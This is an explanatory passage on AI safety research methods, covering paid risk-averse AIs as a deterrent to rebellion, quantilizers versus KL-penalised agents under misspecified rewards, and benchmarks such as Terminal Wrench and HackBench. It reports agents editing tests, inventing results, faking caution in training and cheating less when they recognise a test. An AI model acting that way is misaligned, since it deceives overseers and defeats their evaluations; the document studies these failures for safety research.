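The Qwen students chose correctly far more often when the format of the questions changed. The team tested four variants, which buried the choice in a longer document, put the odds into words, asked for a tool call, or asked for a division of a budget. Over these variants, the students were correct 90 and 95 per cent of the time, while the methods that trained on the benchmark's format managed only 46 to 57 per cent on the Qwen models. One possible reason for the students' improvement is that the original test, unlike the variants, tells the model to think briefly and return only a label, while the character description tells it to write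 out its calculation first.

Unreadable answers are another source of error. The study computes its risk scores only from answers that its program could read. The 69 per cent in the table comes from a comparison method on Qwen3.5-9B, for which the program could read fewer than 95 per cent of the answers on six of the seven question sets. If it could read 90 per cent of the answers and 70 per cent of those were cooperative, the rate over all questions could be anywhere from 63 to 73 per cent. In its tests of general knowledge, the study instead counts unreadable answers as wrong. A benchmark should report the share of unreadable answers and use one rule to score them for every agent.

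### The case for risk-averse AIs

The names of the options come from Forethought's proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs*. Developers would train AIs to be risk-averse about their own resources, then pay them enough that rebelling isn't worth the risk.

With the utility function above, the necessary payments are small. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability $p$ and win almost unlimited resources, and that its developers would keep a promise of payment with probability $s$. If it ends up with nothing otherwise, it prefers to cooperate when the payment exceeds

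$$100\,\ln\frac{s}{s-p} \text{ dollars.}$$

For $p = 0.50$ and $s = 0.51$, the required payment is about \$394, or about 10 cents a day at 10 per cent interest. For $s = 0.9$, it is \$81. For a risk-neutral AI, it would be about half the universe. But if $p$ is at least as large as $s$, no payment is enough. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an AI ten times as risk-averse would rather steal \$10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of \$394.

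Critics object that useful work often requires taking risks. An AI that runs a company or tries to solve a hard research problem can't always take the safe option. Forethought answers that the AI only needs to be cautious with its own resources, like a hedge-fund trader who is careful with personal savings but takes risks with the fund's money because the bonus scheme rewards doing so. This reply works best when someone can measure the results. Safety research is hard to judge, so Forethought suggests paying the AI later, once people can evaluate the work. The AI must then trust a promise about a distant and perhaps very different future.

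A second worry is that the scheme only postpones rebellion. An AI sure of a salary worth \$800 would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97 per cent, and a powerful enough AI might do so. Forethought accepts this, and hopes to pay weaker AIs to do useful safety work and confess to wrong goals before AIs become that powerful. A risk-averse AI might also refuse an instruction that slightly raised the chance of an outcome it considered catastrophic, so Forethought advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal such as maximising human welfare.

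The most serious doubt is whether the training would carry over from small gambles to a real opportunity to seize power, and Forethought concedes that nobody can test this directly. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also fake caution during training. Gemma-4-31B's high score at astronomical stakes is mildly encouraging, but those stakes were hypothetical.

Forethought makes only a limited claim about reward misspecification in this proposal. It argues that developers can reward risk aversion accurately, because a formula gives the correct choice between two gambles. It also accepts that developers might mistakenly reward cheating elsewhere in training, and that an AI could in principle cheat on tasks while being risk-averse about resources. An AI could therefore be as risk-averse as Forethought hopes and still use every exploit it finds.

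### What choices between gambles leave out

A gamble question gives the prizes in the prompt, so there is no proxy reward that could differ from the true one, and none of the options is an exploit. The questions measure how cautious a model is about chance. In the first worked example, that kind of caution made the exploit more attractive. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model will hold back when its reward looks wrong.

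An experimenter could test whether the two kinds of caution occur together by giving one model two matched tasks. The first would be a choice between a certain \$70 and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of winning \$100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing \$100. The gamble averages \$80, but an agent with the target utility values it at about \$51 and takes the \$70. The second would be a programming job in which editing the tests earns full marks and an honest solution earns fewer. The instructions would leave some doubt about whether the user would accept the edit or regard it as sabotage. If character training makes the model take the \$70 but doesn't change how often it edits the tests, its caution about money has not carried over to the reward.

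The instructions should not state the odds that the user would object, since that would reveal to the model how the proxy fails. The experimenter can instead ask the model to estimate those odds before it acts, as Sun and colleagues do. Because the question may itself change the behaviour, it can be included in only half of the runs. A model that edits the tests after estimating a 1 per cent chance of an objection has probably failed to see the problem, whereas one that estimated 40 per cent has seen it and accepted the risk.

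## Running the comparison and judging what it shows

*Scalable Soft Optimization* lists what a first study of quantilizing needs. Kolb wants an environment that has both a misspecified return and a true one and that allows severe over-optimisation. Kolb also wants the study to compare how the agents behave as well as how they score. The baseline is a standard algorithm of the kind developers already use with a KL penalty. Varied environments and ways of failing come later on the list. Kolb warns that a language model small enough for quick, cheap experiments may be too weak for an interesting task.

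A sound comparison needs some further controls. It could run as follows:

1. Run scripted honest and exploiting policies, and have strong agents search for exploits that nobody planned.
2. Measure how often the base distribution produces each exploit.
3. Run an imitator, quantilizers with $q$ from 1 down to below the exploit's frequency, agents with KL penalties of several strengths, a maximiser at several stages of training, and an agent trained on the true reward.
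4. Record each agent's proxy reward, true reward, exploit rate and distance from the base distribution, and plot both rewards against that distance.
5. Fix the rule for choosing $q$ before looking at any true rewards, and report the chosen agent's results on new runs.

The plot shows over-optimisation where the true reward falls while the proxy reward is still rising. If both fall, training has probably failed. If the true reward never falls, the sweep may have stopped too early. For a risk-sensitive agent, the sweep runs over the CVaR fraction instead of $q$, and the main control is an agent that maximises the average of the same candidate rewards.

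Kolb's method treats the quantilizer and the KL-penalised agent as two extremes of one family. A run with return $r$ gets the weight $\sigma((r-b)/w)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. As $w$ shrinks, the weights approach 1 for runs above the threshold $b$ and 0 for runs below it, as in a quantilizer. As $b$ grows, the weights become proportional to $e^{r/w}$, as under a KL penalty. An experimenter can therefore run both agents with the same code, which avoids the spurious differences that separate implementations often introduce.

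### Checks before training

Scripted policies like Osei's in the cleaning gridworld confirm that the proxy and true rewards diverge, and they also provide a proxy score to compare with the maximiser's. If the trained maximiser earns less proxy reward than the exploiting script, it hasn't mastered the exploit, so a high true reward isn't evidence that maximising is safe. Maximisers often fall short in this way. Carey's Hopper maximiser may have had too little training, and only two of the eight models in Countdown-Code found an exploit through reinforcement learning alone.

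A script covers only the exploits that the designer thought of. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for command-line agents and told language models to pass the tests without solving the tasks as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed exploits in 331 tasks, or 18 per cent. In most of the recorded exploits, the agent wrote a program that passed every test but contained no real logic.

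Unplanned exploits are a particular problem for benchmarks that log only planted ones. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clean base environment. A search like the one in *Terminal Wrench* is a good way to check this assumption, preferably with several models, because models differ in how often they cheat when told to. In the second round, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task honestly in 42 per cent of its attempts, compared with 2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the exploit rates from such a search do not estimate $p$, because the base distribution normally involves no instruction to cheat.

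If a language model has to identify the exploits, it should see the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Bercovich and colleagues' judge caught 82 per cent of exploits when given the full record and 44 per cent when given only the actions, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs.

### Equal distance from the base distribution

The result of comparing agents at equal distance from the base distribution depends on how one measures distance. The KL-penalised agent earns the most proxy reward among agents with a given KL divergence, while the quantilizer earns the most among agents that raise no probability by more than a given factor.

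In the earlier example, honest actions have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one base action in a thousand is an exploit with a true reward of −10. Here the exploits have a proxy reward of 2. For this case, the table compares the best quantilizer with KL-penalised agents that match it in one respect.

| Agent | KL divergence | Greatest factor | Proxy reward | Exploits | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
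| Quantilizer, $q = 0.15$ | 1.90 | 6.7 | 0.93 | 0.7% | 0.85 |
| KL penalty, same divergence | 1.90 | 306 | 1.16 | 31% | −2.51 |
| KL penalty, same proxy reward | 0.94 | 141 | 0.93 | 14% | −0.76 |
| KL penalty, same greatest factor | 0.08 | 6.7 | 0.62 | 0.7% | 0.54 |

The quantilizer earns more true reward in all three comparisons, but its lead ranges from 0.3 to 3.4. The last row is about the best that any KL penalty can achieve here, so it compares the two methods at their best settings. The lead also depends on the exploits' proxy reward. If that reward were only 1.05, the best KL-penalised agent would earn 0.75.

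It is therefore best to report both measures of distance, with a comparison at equal proxy reward. For a language model, the experimenter can estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the trained model's outputs. The greatest factor is harder to measure, because the largest ratio in a sample gives only a lower limit on it.

### How many runs a rare disaster demands

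Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each run. The chance that $n$ independent runs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a clean record:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003 per cent for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. By the same rule, ruling out a rate above that threshold takes about 100,000 conversations without the misbehaviour.

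Many published reports of zero failures are much weaker evidence than this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never read its opponent's instructions in Roth and colleagues' two-player games, but with only five series in each of eight games, the true rate at which it does so could still be about 7 per cent. The rule also holds only if the experimenter notices every failure. If a judge catches only 44 per cent of exploits, the experimenter needs about 6,800 runs instead of 3,000.

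Comparing the exploit rates of two agents takes more runs than ruling out a given rate for one agent. An experimenter needs about 23,500 runs of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an exploit rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent.

Repeated runs of one trained agent test that agent, not the training method. If training produces an exploiting agent one time in ten, an experimenter who trains five agents has a 59 per cent chance of seeing no such agent, however many runs each one completes. Even if none of ten trained agents exploits, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of exploiting agents is 26 per cent.

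The experimenter needs to inspect closely only the top fraction of runs, because an exploit affects a quantilizer only if it reaches that fraction. With 100,000 runs from the base distribution and $q = 0.01$, that means the top 1,000.

### What an average hides

The quantilizer in the table has an average true reward of 0.85. It earns about 0.93 in more than 99 per cent of runs and −10 in the rest. A steady agent that earned exactly 0.85 every time would have the same average, but if −10 stood for a serious accident, most designers would prefer the steady agent. The median would be even more misleading than the average, because it would rank the quantilizer higher. The average over the worst 1 per cent of runs distinguishes them clearly, because it is −6.4 for the quantilizer and 0.85 for the steady agent.

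Taylor's guarantee allows this because it limits only the expected cost. The results of Everitt and colleagues' quantilizing agent also varied widely from run to run on the board with one corrupted tile. A study should therefore report the exploit rate and the CVaR of the true reward alongside the mean. The rare failures also make the mean hard to measure. In this example, it takes about 8,000 runs to reduce its standard error to 0.01.

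### Choosing q without the true reward

A designer with a real task can't choose $q$ by its true reward, so the peak of the curve overstates what a quantilizer would achieve in use. Reporting the peak also favours settings that scored well by luck. If ten settings were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best-looking one would appear, on average, about 1.5 standard errors better than it is.

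One remedy is to choose $q$ on some environments and report results on others. This works only if the exploits are about equally common in both, since the best $q$ depends on $p$. Another remedy is to derive $q$ from Taylor's guarantee. The designer estimates $k$, the base distribution's average hidden cost, and picks the $q$ that maximises the expected proxy reward minus $k/q$. This requires a good estimate of $k$ but no true rewards. In the example, exploits lose 12 points of hidden reward and occur once in a thousand actions, so $k$ is 0.012.

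| Designer's estimate of $k$ | Chosen $q$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Correct | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Ten times too low | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Overestimating the harm lowers the quantilizer's score by 0.12, while underestimating it by the same factor lowers the score by 0.41, leaving it below the imitator's 0.49. A benchmark could run all three estimates to show how the method performs when the designer's estimate is somewhat wrong. The peak of the curve is still worth reporting as an upper limit. Penalty strengths for the KL-penalised agents need to be varied in the same way.

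### Tasks without a known true reward

All these measurements require a true reward that the experimenter can compute, which isn't available for the tasks where safety matters most. If a designer could write down everything that matters in running a company, they would train the agent on that reward. Benchmarks therefore test agents on reward errors that somebody already understands.

The 2026 study of correlated proxies scored each agent on many plausible true rewards, which makes the result depend less on one guess. A developer can also record a forecast before releasing an agent and check it afterwards. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures.

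Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in use. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had appeared with GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and measured 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as tools that behaved differently. A developer could test the formula $p/q$ in the same way, by measuring $p$ in a simulation and then counting exploits after release. This check can't prevent the first failures, so it suits errors that people can correct.

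### Planted and natural exploits

Benchmark designers know where a planted exploit is and choose how often it appears, but it may not resemble the flaws that agents find in practice. Khalifa and colleagues object to artificial loopholes for this reason, so they gave their models write access to the test file, a flaw that researchers had documented in companies' training systems.

Natural exploits are hard to collect. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes building HackBench, a set of records in which AI agents cheat while doing machine-learning research. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and when they cheated anyway, they used only a few methods, such as inventing results or reporting results from the luckiest random seeds. The final set has 41 records with natural exploits and 128 with exploits the team inserted. Inserting exploits made the labels certain and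 let the team choose each exploit's type and position.

Demonstrations may also determine which exploit an agent uses. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned from o4-mini's attempts, almost always cheated by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating without demonstrations, changed the puzzle's target number instead. The models also differ in size, so this is only suggestive, but a benchmark with a single planted exploit may be a poor guide to the exploits an agent would find by itself. However, Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned on the puzzle carried over to ordinary programming problems, so an artificial task can still be relevant.

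The two kinds of exploit are best used together. Planted exploits let the experimenter set $p$ and trace the full curve. The tasks in *Terminal Wrench* could then serve as a second test, with $q$ chosen beforehand. If the quantilizer does well only on the planted exploits, that result was probably an artefact of the design.

### Luck and mixed difficulties

In a complex environment, the effect of $q$ can be hard to separate from other problems. An agent may earn little true reward because rewards arrive late, the screen is full of irrelevant detail, or its random seed was unlucky. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) argues for starting with small artificial environments where the experimenter controls each difficulty separately. The software can set, among other things, how long rewards are delayed, how many sequences of states earn a reward, and how much chance affects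 the agent's moves.

Agents also take little compute to train in such environments. Training a DQN took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, compared with four days of processor time on an Atari game. At those rates, training 3,000 agents would take about 29 hours in the small environment and 33 years of processor time on Atari.

A simple environment makes faults in the agents easier to spot. Rajan and colleagues noticed that Rainbow was doing worse than the simpler DQN on one of their tasks, and traced this to a fault in the software library's version of Rainbow, in the component that adds noise to the network to make the agent explore. A maximiser with such a fault might look safe because it never comes across a planted exploit.

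MDP Playground would need a different kind of reward error before it could test quantilizers. It can add normally distributed noise to the reward, but it draws new noise at every step, so the errors average out and the best policy stays the same. To misspecify the reward, the designer would have to draw one error for each state, preferably from a distribution with occasional large values, and keep it fixed. The software accepts custom reward functions, so this should be easy.

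Rajan and colleagues found that some broad trends in small environments carry over to complex ones. For example, the length of a time step mattered in a small task, and tuning it in complex tasks improved performance by up to 100 per cent. But they also say that the best settings don't transfer, and that small tasks may not reveal finer differences between agents. Finding that a value of $q$ works well in a toy environment is therefore no reason to use it in a large one. The experimenter should look for the same pattern at both scales, and can use the software's wrappers to add one difficulty at a time to Atari games and simulated robots.

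### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a Q-learner on a small board, may notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. On a task with a planted exploit, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 per cent). Fable 5.2 still exploited an accidental flaw in a public benchmark task, which suggests that planted traps can make such a model look more honest than it is.

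Quantilizing magnifies this kind of error. Suppose the base model cheats 7 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 34 per cent when it doesn't. If exploits outscore all honest answers, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ would cheat in 14 per cent of test runs but 68 per cent of real ones. An experimenter relying on the test would choose too small a $q$.

The effect doesn't always run in this direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*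 (2026) cites similarly mixed findings from other studies.

Developers don't always measure how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The report gave little or no estimate of how this had changed the model's behaviour.

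Greater realism makes tests harder to recognise, but only up to a point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated coding assistant that closely copies a real one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary tasks through it and asked models to tell the resulting records from real ones. The best model was right only 62 per cent of the time. However, the models still recognised tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, because the task itself looked suspicious. Removing detail may not help either, since AISI warns that an agent can take an empty environment as a sign of a test.

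These findings favour testing quantilizers with exploits that occur in ordinary work, such as a weak test in a routine programming job. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that replays an agent's real activity and adds the test only at the end. An experimenter could also draw the whole base distribution from that starting point.

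In any environment, it is worth running every agent both with and without a statement that it is being tested. If the exploit rates differ, the measured $p$ is unreliable, and so is any $q$ based on it. Equal rates are weaker evidence of reliability, because the model may have recognised the test in both cases.
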